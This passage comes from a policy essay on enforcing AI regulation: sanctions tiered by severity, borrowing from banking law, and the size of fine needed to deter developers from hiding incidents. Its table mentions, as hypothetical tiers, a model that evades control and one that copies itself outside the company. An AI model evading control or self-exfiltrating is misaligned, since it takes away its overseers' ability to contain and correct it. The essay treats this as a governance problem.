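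The theory and the law can conflict here. A developer that tells a court that no state may regulate its models sounds dismissive, and the theory recommends responding to dismissiveness with power. But the law protects its right to make that argument, and the developer may be obeying every rule. Officials should therefore leave lawsuits, lobbying, donations and public criticism out of any decision about sanctions. They can still act on missed deadlines, withheld records and false statements. Posture is therefore less useful for setting sanctions, because some of the clearest signs of it are legally protected.

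### When there may be no second chance

Starting with persuasion assumes that a failure will leave time for a tougher response. Baldwin and Black point out that potentially catastrophic risks may call for going straight to the higher levels of the pyramid. If thieves copy a dangerous model, a later fine won't recover the copy. A committed developer could also cause such a loss through incompetence or bad luck.

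One solution is to let the severity of the risk set a minimum response for every developer, with posture affecting only what the regulator does above that minimum. American banking law already works somewhat like this. Baldwin and Black mention its rules on "prompt corrective action", which tie regulators' responses to a bank's capital. When a bank's tangible equity falls to 2 per cent of its assets, regulators must generally appoint a receiver or conservator within 90 days, however cooperative its managers are.

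| Severity | Minimum for every developer | What posture may change |
|---|---|---|
| A late or incomplete document, with no dangerous event | Correction and a standard fine | Tone, deadlines and follow-up |
| A model evades control, but the developer contains it | The model stays offline until an outsider checks the repair | How closely the office watches the developer afterwards |
| A model could help cause mass deaths, or has copied itself outside the company | Immediate suspension of the model and of work on its successors | Only what happens after experts agree that the danger has passed |

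An automatic minimum could discourage honest reporting. Suppose a suspension would cost a developer $200 million, and a concealed incident has a 25 per cent chance of coming to light. If it does, the developer suffers the suspension anyway and pays a fine, F, for hiding it. Concealment stops paying only when

0.25 × (200 + F) > 200,

which requires a fine of more than $600 million. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is far too small. The European maximum would be large enough for a company with a turnover above $20 billion. Better detection would help as well. At a 50 per cent chance of discovery, the necessary fine falls to $200 million.

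Officials may also not know at first how severe an incident is, and the developer holds most of the evidence. They could assume the more serious level and suspend the model for a few days while an engineer reads the logs. A developer that opens its logs immediately would usually have the suspension lifted sooner. This advantage is fair, because the cooperative firm has removed the uncertainty that justified the suspension.

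A minimum response that applies only after an incident comes too late for a catastrophe that gives no warning. For those risks, the response has to depend on what a model can do, even if nobody has misused it yet. The response in June 2026 seems to have been made on that basis. Regulators would need to test the most capable models before release, and in the United States such tests are still voluntary for developers.
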